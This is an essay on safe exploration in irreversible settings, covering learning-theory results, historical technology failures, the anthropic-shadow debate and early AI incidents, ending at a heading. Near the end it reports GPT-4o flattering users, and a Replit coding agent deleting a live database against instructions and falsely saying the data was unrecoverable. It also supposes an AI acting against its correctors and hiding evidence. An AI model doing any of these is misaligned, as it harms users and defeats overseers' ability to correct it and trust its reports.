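Researchers usually judge an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it collects and what it could have collected by acting optimally from the start. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step falls towards zero. An agent that wastes its first thousand steps can still meet this standard, because the loss is negligible over a billion steps. Agents can therefore try everything and still meet it, and many algorithms favour whatever the agent has tried least.

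Learning by trial and error works only if the agent can recover from everything it tries. Researchers call this assumption ergodicity, which here means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) wrote in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complained that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover from a crash. A human beginner keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if it is shut down, but the standard algorithms include no such precaution. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives "fatal states" as a case where the assumption fails.

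Some researchers avoid the problem of permanent mistakes by returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, as in a video game. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that by this standard an agent permanently stuck in a terrible state counts as a success, since nothing it could do there would be any better. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) writes that sufficiently general algorithms with this kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter, where a trap is a state in which losses keep growing in proportion to time, whatever the agent does.

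### A button that might end everything

Kosoy's counterexample has two buttons and two possible worlds. In the first world, button A gives one point every round, and button B leads to a state that never gives any points again. In the second world, the buttons are swapped. The learner finds out which world it is in after one press, but if it pressed the wrong button, it can no longer get any points. If the learner presses A first with probability $p$, it expects to lose $(1-p)T$ points over $T$ rounds in the first world and $pT$ in the second. These losses add up to $T$, so any learner expects to lose at least half of the $T$ available points in at least one of the worlds.

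Waiting doesn't help a learner that sees nothing new while it waits. Suppose the learner has one button and earns half a point each round it leaves the button alone. In the good world, pressing the button earns a full point every round from then on. In the bad world, the learner earns no more points after pressing it. A learner that waits $t$ of the $T$ rounds and then presses loses $t/2$ points in the good world, compared with pressing at once, and $(T-t)/2$ in the bad world, compared with never pressing. These losses add up to $T/2$ for every $t$, so waiting longer reduces the loss in the bad world only by increasing the loss in the good world by the same amount.

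Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can't safely ignore it or try it. They conclude that no meaningful guarantee is possible without some further assumption. Both sides of the AI debate could use the example, since Wildavsky worried about wasting the benefits by refusing to act and Yudkowsky worries about the disaster. Which of them is right depends on how likely each outcome is and how much is at stake in it, and the learner has to find that out without trying the action.

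### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a bleaker result about agents that meet a much weaker standard, called asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent trapped in a pit still meets this standard if it eventually does as well as it can there. They assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning a course of action that keeps rewards close to the maximum forever.

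Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or eventually go out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either something destroys the agent or the agent loses the ability to bring that about. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. In the real world, almost any useful ability can also be fatal, and even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an agent without such means could do almost nothing useful.

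The proof starts with the assumption that the agent gives up on some course of action after trying it a hundred times. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, the next attempt would bring maximum rewards forever. The agent's guarantee has to cover that world too, so the agent can't give up. It must keep returning to every course of action without end, including any that has some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying it. Its chance of surviving $k$ of those attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

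One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

The theorem is a strong argument against trying everything, but even Wildavsky didn't propose that. An agent can decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a safe half point per step or try an action that may start yielding a full point at some unknown time. There is an even chance that the action never will. With the beliefs they give the agent, one early try is worthwhile. After a failed try at step 100, the chance that the action will ever yield the point has dropped to 1 in 103, and the agent does better to stop,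 even though it may never learn whether the action would have worked.

### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose an action when it stands to learn a lot. When the mentor isn't choosing, Mentee takes the action it currently estimates to be best. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while handing over control less and less often.

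They tested Mentee on a simulated ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap with a heavy, permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor or the three comparison agents, which explored on their own until they fell into a trap. It called on the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it could still cause a disaster by acting on a mistaken belief.

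Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much help an agent needs. They first proved that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, the situations an agent could face might lie along a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to choose correctly in the next. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long run these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

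The positive result needs two more assumptions. The first is that an action the mentor showed to be safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, though less reliably the more the situations differ. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. The second is that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when no catastrophe is possible. The agent can then follow an ordinary algorithm in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. As runs get longer, both the share of steps on which it asks for help and its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, go to zero.

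The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in an environment with irreversible moves, no resets and endlessly many situations. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Both therefore become a vanishing share of the run, but only slowly when situations are complicated. In a run of a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions if one number describes a situation, 530,000 if it takes ten, and 930,000 if it takes a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

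The assumption that the agent has a mentor is the hardest to meet in the AI case. The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it offers little assurance of safety unless the mentor is almost always safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that if an application has no such mentor, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". Human surgeons can supervise a surgical robot because they already know how to operate, but nobody has experience of handling an AI that could take over from humanity.

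In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replaced the mentor with the option of doing nothing. Doing nothing always scores zero and teaches the agent nothing, while acting can gain at most one point but lose any amount. They proved that an agent that always acts at the first opportunity, as standard algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss. But no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a good result if everything the agent meets is very unfamiliar, because the agent then has no safe way to find out whether acting is worthwhile.

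Between these extremes, an agent can do well in the long run by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones and avoiding those where evidence already shows harm. This supports moving away from safe systems in small steps. But Liaw and Plaut assume the payoff changes gradually as situations become less familiar, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether anything similar holds for AI.

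### Surviving a series of critical tries

If humanity faces several critical tries, it has to survive all of them, so the chances multiply. Let $p_k$ be the risk of failure on try $k$, given that every earlier try succeeded. The chance of surviving $n$ tries is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If each try carries a 1 per cent risk, people's chance of surviving 69 tries is about 50 per cent, and their chance of surviving 100 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

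That calculation assumes that the risk at each try is independent. Suppose instead that developers use the same method every time, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that the method is flawed and fails at the first attempt. The first success then shows that the method works, and the chance of surviving all 100 tries is 99 per cent. A quoted risk "per try" therefore means little unless we know how far later tries repeat earlier ones. A series of increasingly capable AIs probably falls between these two cases, because each generation reuses methods that have worked before but also brings some new risk.

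To have any chance of surviving an endless series, people must reduce the risk fast enough for the sum of all the risks to stay finite. The reason is that $1-p$ is never more than $e^{-p}$, so the chance of survival is at most

$$e^{-(p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_n)}$$

If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the chance of never failing goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then after some point the remaining risks add up to less than one half, and the chance of a failure after that point can't be greater than their sum. As long as no single try is certain to fail, people also have some chance of reaching that point, so the chance of never failing stays above zero.

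A commenter on *Irretrievability* had pointed out that risks shrinking only in proportion to 1/*n* end in failure. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the survival chances multiply to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{4}\times\cdots\times\tfrac{n}{n+1}=\tfrac{1}{n+1}$$

which falls to zero. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, most of the terms cancel again, but this time the product after $n$ tries is

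$$\tfrac{n+2}{2(n+1)}$$

which settles at one half. If the first try carries a 10 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 81 per cent.

In the first of these series, ruin is certain even though the average risk per try also falls to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require an agent's total extra risk to vanish, whereas ordinary learning theory requires this only of the average. Ruin can still take many tries to occur. If the risks start at 1/100 and continue with 1/101, 1/102 and so on, people have about an even chance of surviving the first hundred tries. They could also avoid ruin by stopping, or by reaching a point where further tries carry no risk.

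### What a clean record can show

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a run of successes proves about safety. If each trial fails with probability $p$, then $n$ trials in a row succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper written for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate much above 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent.

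Under the rule, showing that a risk is tiny takes a very long record without failures. Tegmark's example of a safety standard to meet before deployment was a nuclear meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years. Demonstrating that from the record alone would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. A company building a new kind of reactor can't have such a record, so it has to calculate the risk from what it knows about the design. Failure can also remain likely after a clean record. A hundred successes without a failure are compatible with a risk of 3 per cent per try, and at that rate the chance of another hundred without a failure is only about 5 per cent.

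O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, notes that even this holds only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure stays constant. A thousand safe conversations with a weak AI don't limit the risk from a stronger one to 3 in 1,000 unless the two are alike in whatever would cause the failure. Counting critical tries wouldn't help either, because anyone still alive to count them would find no failures, however high the risk had been.

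The rule also leaves out everything people know apart from the count. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that this knowledge is especially valuable when nothing has yet gone wrong. Assuming ignorance instead is not neutral, because two standard ways of expressing it give different expected risks, about 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent after 100 trials without a failure. Winkler and colleagues also warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and they recommend being "candid" instead. For AI, that would mean stating how much of a risk estimate comes from testing and how much from theory or judgement.

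### What learners can know beforehand

The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees that hold across a very wide range of possible worlds. They don't show that the actual world contains a trap, or that a powerful AI would be one. They also constrain a learner much less if it starts with some knowledge. Kosoy points out that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do, so the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. This doesn't cover running a superintelligence safely, which no person can yet do.

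Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, show how far prior knowledge could go in principle. Their agent has a mentor and starts with a list of possible worlds. It considers the most probable ones, which together make up, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. If the true world is on the list and the agent is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never cause something that has never happened before, unless the mentor does it first. The designers don't have to specify which events they fear. In general, however, nobody could carry out the calculations.

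Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only while it could probably still get home. They emphasise that a way home must exist and the agent must know it. Suppose an explorer has two equally likely maps, and the route back from a certain place is different on each. Going there is unsafe even though both maps show a route back, because the explorer wouldn't know which one to take. Similarly, a method for correcting a misaligned AI would be little use if nobody could identify that method in time. Moldovan and Abbeel add that an agent must be able to learn about dangerous places before visiting them. For instance, a rover that slips on a gentle slope could infer something about the steep one beside it.

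Children learn about danger in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown dangers to avoid. Christiano and Marks hope developers will likewise learn from failures in weaker AIs. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of learning, such as when someone becomes more careful about food after recovering from serious food poisoning.

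## Which past technological failures could be corrected, and why

The irreversibility argument assumes that past technologies became safe through failures that people survived and corrected. This is roughly true of boilers, airliners and medicines, but much less true of leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals, and species that people released and couldn't recapture. With nuclear weapons, people have so far avoided the worst failure rather than learned from it.

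### Boilers, an airliner and a sedative

Wildavsky's example was the steam engine. In 1803 one of Richard Trevithick's new high-pressure engines blew up at Greenwich and killed four men. Trevithick blamed careless operation, but added a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt and let the steam out if the boiler ran dry.

Boilers went on exploding for more than a century, because manufacturers built far more of them and owners had little reason to pay for safety. When the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in April 1865, well over 1,000 people died, many of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law two years later, and American mechanical engineers completed their first model code for the whole country in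 1914, 111 years after the 1803 explosion at Greenwich.

Even the worst steam boiler explosions left nearly everyone else free to investigate. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to burst boilers on purpose and test rival theories, including one that blamed explosive gas formed from the water. Learning was slow and thousands of people died in the process, but no single explosion could prevent further experiments.

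Events moved much faster with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. A Comet broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its fleet while engineers, who suspected fire among other causes, made dozens of changes. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

Investigators at Farnborough then sank a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. It burst in June, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal around openings in the cabin. They had found the cause less than six months after the Elba crash, and a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers by October 1958.

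De Havilland had tested for this kind of failure before the Comet entered service. Its test section lasted about 16,000 simulated flights, while the aircraft lost near Elba had made only 1,290. Engineers had earlier put the same section under extra pressure to check its strength, which accidentally made the metal around the weak points more resistant to cracking. So the test was misleading, and the first repair addressed the wrong fault. People died because of both mistakes, but the mistakes could be corrected because there were other Comets to examine and enough time between crashes to ground them. Wildavsky could cite the Comet as a success for trial and error, and Yudkowsky could cite it as evidence that competent engineers, working with well-understood materials, can misjudge how a test differs from real use.

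The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in October 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. The first known victim, the daughter of one of the manufacturer's employees, had been born at Christmas 1956. For years doctors thought the deformities were unrelated. William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany linked them to the drug in 1961, and the company withdrew it in Germany that November. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died soon after birth.

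The United States avoided most of this because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve the drug. She thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate, and reports of nerve damage in adults made her more suspicious. The company had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for trials, and the agency later counted 17 affected children. In 1962 Congress gave the agency stronger powers over new drugs.

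Thalidomide therefore only partly supports the idea that technologies became safe through failure. Requiring approval before sale protected Americans before anyone knew what the drug did to a foetus. Biologists also paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s before any accident had happened. But Congress acted because of the harm in countries that had approved thalidomide, and Kelsey's caution would have been much harder to defend if every country had refused the drug and nobody had learned what it did.

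### Harm that outlasted its correction

Leaded petrol first went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. In October 1924 workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery began to hallucinate, and five of them died. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study. The industry funded most of the research over the next four decades.

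Part of the difficulty was that almost everyone had been exposed to lead. Industry scientists found it in everybody and assumed it was natural. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had built an extremely clean laboratory to measure the age of the Earth, realised that outside lead was contaminating almost every sample. In 1965 he argued that the typical American carried about a hundred times the natural amount. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

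Leaded petrol for cars stayed on sale for 98 years, although ethanol was available as a known alternative from the beginning. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Lead that cars released decades ago is still in soil and in older people's bones, and nobody can restore the intelligence that children lost to it.

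Thomas Midgley, the engineer who discovered the lead additive, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, so they were safer than the gases refrigerators then used, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals, in September 1987.

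The correction worked, but the ozone layer is still recovering. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. According to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment. The next one, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of 2026 and may revise them.

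Ozone-depleting chemicals last so long that old products keep releasing them. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) mentions building insulation and landfills as continuing sources. Bad weather can also hide the progress for a year. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the ozone hole with NASA, reported in November that an unusually strong polar vortex had made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

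The treaty itself turned out to need correcting. It exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that both assumptions were wrong. This use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent leaks, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years, until about 2073. Even without the delay, the date would be about 2066, well after the WMO's estimate of 2040 for the world outside the poles, so the two estimates evidently measure recovery differently.

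People were also lucky that scientists recognized the danger of CFCs about a decade before the damage. Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had developed similar compounds based on bromine, he thought, a catastrophic ozone hole could have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

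The third case in this group hardly harmed people. In 1935 Queensland's sugar researchers imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles ruining the crop. They had some reason for confidence, since an imported moth had recently cleared vast areas of an invasive cactus. The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The federal government briefly stopped further releases, then allowed them again.

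The cane toads brought to Australia to control beetles did little to control them, but they bred rapidly and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them, such as the northern quoll. Estimates now put the population at about 200 million. The toads have also become better at spreading, because those with the longest legs reach new territory first and breed with one another there. People have removed invasive rats from whole islands, including South Georgia, but nobody knows how to remove the toads from a continent. Australians can still study the toads and protect some native species, so humanity can recover from the harm even though it is irreversible.

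### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. In June 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

Nothing physical prevents a country from giving up its nuclear weapons. South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990, and the world's total has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The main rivals have not disarmed fully because each fears being the only one without nuclear weapons. Companies racing to deploy AI are in a similar position.

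On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He reported a false alarm, although he could not be certain. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

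Nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have launched a counterattack if he had reported the warning as genuine. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, so they would have had only minutes to decide. It is also uncertain whether humanity could have recovered from a nuclear war. People would probably have survived in many countries, but if the war had ruined harvests around the world, they might have taken a very long time to rebuild.

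The Soviet Union could correct its warning system after a false alarm because the alarm had not led to war. Washington and Moscow also learned from the Cuban Missile Crisis, and afterwards set up a direct line for emergencies. Near misses like these let people learn about disasters that would be too destructive to learn from directly. But they help only when somebody notices them, reports them honestly and understands how close they came to disaster, and governments often keep the details secret for decades.

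### What recovery depended on

Four conditions account for most of the difference between these cases. Some capable people must be unaffected by the damage. They must be able to trace the harm to its cause, and to replace the design or do without it. The harm must also grow more slowly than the response to it, though a single accident can be fast. A Comet airliner broke up in seconds, but the crashes were months apart, and an airline could ground its fleet in a day.

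| Case | Capable people outside the damage | Traceable cause | Replaceable design | Harm slower than the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes, after long disputes | Yes | Yes, because each explosion was local |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, in under six months | Yes | Yes |
| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes, after nearly five years | Yes | Partly |
| Leaded petrol | Few unexposed, but people could still act | Yes, against industry resistance | Yes | No, because the response took decades |
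| CFCs | None, but people could still act | Yes, before anyone saw the hole | Yes | Only just |
| Cane toads | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full nuclear war | Uncertain | Probably | Not so far | No |

These cases are a small selection, and a different one could make the past look safer or more dangerous. But they are enough to qualify the premise that past technological failures could be corrected. Society recovered from every failure that happened, though many victims did not. The recovery sometimes took a century, and with CFCs it depended on a lucky choice of chemical. Well before modern AI, people also built nuclear weapons, which could destroy most of what people would need to correct a failure, and they still have them.

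On each of the four conditions, AI seems to differ from the hardest past cases only in degree. A model that has copied itself across many servers would be difficult to remove, as cane toads are. AI systems might act faster than officials can respond, as nuclear missiles can. The cause of an AI failure might be hard to trace, but lead poisoning also went unrecognised for a long time. A misaligned AI that took over would fail all four conditions at once, which even nuclear war might not do.

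AI also seems to differ from these past cases in kind, because a misaligned system could itself oppose correction. In each past case, the opposition came from people, such as the lead industry or thalidomide's manufacturer, and other people could eventually overrule them. Boilers and bombs could not plan against correction, and neither could toads, although they evolve. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI could work out who was likely to correct it, act against those people first, and hide the evidence of what it had done.

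This distinction applies only to an AI that has such aims and enough ability to pursue them. A system that makes mistakes, however damaging, is much more like the Comet, and engineers can expect their fixes to last. The historical evidence therefore supports the reply from irreversibility for failures caused by an AI pursuing such aims, but gives little reason to treat other AI failures differently from past accidents.

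### Whether survival distorts the record

People can only study a history in which humanity survived, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. This is a well-known objection to the optimistic argument that humanity will probably survive the next technology because it has survived every one so far.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) presents a simple model of this idea, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past events that nobody could discover because they would have left no one to look. The paper argues that this shadow makes people underestimate how often potentially fatal disasters occur.

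Their example can be put in terms of 1,000 planets like Earth. On each planet there is an even chance of a giant eruption in a given period, and when one occurs there is a 10 per cent chance that people survive. About 500 planets have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50 have an eruption in their past. If $P$ is the chance of an eruption and $Q$ the chance of surviving it, the share is

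$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}=\frac{0.05}{0.55}\approx 9\%$$

The real chance was 50 per cent, 5.5 times the frequency the survivors find in their records. The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They don't think this makes every such risk unknowable, because evidence from elsewhere can help. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes instead of relying only on craters, and can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star from what they know about nearby stars.

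A harder example is the fear that a particle accelerator could set off a process that destroys the planet. Physicists had argued that accelerators were safe because the Earth has survived more violent collisions from cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers on Earth could only ever find that it had survived. They prefer Tegmark and Bostrom's argument, which compares the Earth's age with the ages of other planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

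Some people have applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. According to *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, they argue that humanity could have destroyed itself in the 1960s in 99 per cent of possible worlds, and anyone alive today would still have been born in one of the others. They conclude that humanity's survival of the Cold War is not evidence of anything.

### Objections to the anthropic shadow

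The main published reply is by the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. Thomas accepts that a survivor's records will contain fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But surviving is also evidence about the rate, because long survival is more likely where disasters are rare. He claims that these two effects cancel out.

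Suppose there are also 1,000 safer planets, each with a 10 per cent chance of an eruption, and nobody on any planet knows which kind they live on.

| Kind of planet | No eruption | Eruption, people survive | Eruption, nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (50% chance) | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Safer (10% chance) | 900 | 10 | 90 |

Of every 1,400 planets whose people find no eruption in their past, 900, or about 64 per cent, are of the safer kind. An observer who could never have died in an eruption would get the same answer by comparing the 90 per cent chance of quiet on a safer planet with the 50 per cent chance on a dangerous one. People who do find an eruption should put the odds that they are on a dangerous planet at five to one. The same comparison gives those odds too, so the 540 dead planets change neither conclusion.

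The result holds for longer records. If eruptions happen independently with probability $p$ in each period and people survive each one with probability $q$, the chance that they survive $n$ periods and find $k$ eruptions is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}q^k$$

The factor $q^k$ is the same for every value of $p$, so it doesn't affect which value fits the record best. With enough periods, the best estimate is close to the observed frequency. Thomas says that in the extreme case where every eruption is fatal, a long history without one should make people confident that eruptions are rare, just as 1,000 tails in a row should make them confident that a coin hardly ever lands heads.

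Thomas thinks a misleading comparison makes the shadow look more important than it is. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about the number of smaller fish, because those fish would slip through. But if the net's maker had designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the holes would be evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the fact that people exist after so many generations is evidence about the dangers those generations faced.

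Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who studies the Earth's history and whose life never depended on it. She can treat the eruptions like coin tosses, and Thomas sees no good reason for someone on Earth to treat them differently. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about cause and effect. The rate of disasters affects our existence only by affecting which disasters happen, so once we know which ones happened, we learn nothing more about the rate from the fact that we exist.

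Some of the disagreement remains because philosophers haven't agreed on a rule for using one's own existence as evidence. Under one rule, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under another, the pool also includes all those who might have existed. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* argues that there is no anthropic shadow under either rule.

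The discussion under *ssa rejects anthropic shadow too* tests this with a hypothetical cold war on 100 planets. The war destroys 99 of them in a dangerous universe and 10 in a safer one. If equal numbers of people live before and after the war on each surviving planet, about 1 per cent of observers in the dangerous universe live after it, compared with 47 per cent in the safer one. Living after the war is therefore strong evidence for the safer universe. Under the second rule, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the safer universe.

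One commenter found that the shadow returns if people compare themselves only with others who live after the invention of nuclear weapons, and the model puts all of those people after the war. The first rule then gives them no reason to prefer either universe. The reply was that this is an odd group to choose, because someone who used it would learn nothing from the cold war they had survived but would learn from the next one. Thomas and the other critics seem to have the better argument, because they can explain why survival counts as evidence, whereas the shadow depends on a particular choice of comparison group. Survivors will always find zero fatal disasters in their past, but if the risk had been very high, probably nobody would have survived.

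Rejecting the anthropic shadow argument doesn't make the record of avoiding nuclear war reassuring, because the record is short. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. By the rule of three, 77 years without a nuclear war between them rules out an annual risk much above 4 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, which most people would find alarming, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would still be about 46 per cent. The safety record of boilers and airliners adds nothing to this evidence, because neither could have killed everyone.

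Details of near misses can improve the estimate. Another participant in the discussion of the 100 planets suggested examining each one to see what had prevented the disaster. The danger was smaller than it appears if most officers in Petrov's position would have done the same, and larger if the outcome depended on which officer was on duty. There is no record of near misses yet for an AI takeover.

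## AI failures so far and what it took to undo them

AI systems have already failed, both in use and in testing. In the best-documented cases, people repaired most of the damage, but sometimes months passed before anyone noticed the failure.

### A flattering chatbot and a deleted database

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse. Users posted screenshots, including one of it congratulating someone for stopping their medication. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

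OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company could restore the old model but not undo decisions that people had made on the new one's advice.

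Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether was harder. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users complained. People had become attached to the model, which did nothing itself to resist removal.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs by itself. He had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out within a day. The agent wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. Replit apologised and began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Lemkin apparently lost nothing important, but he would have lost the database if he had believed the agent.

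### Agents on other people's computers

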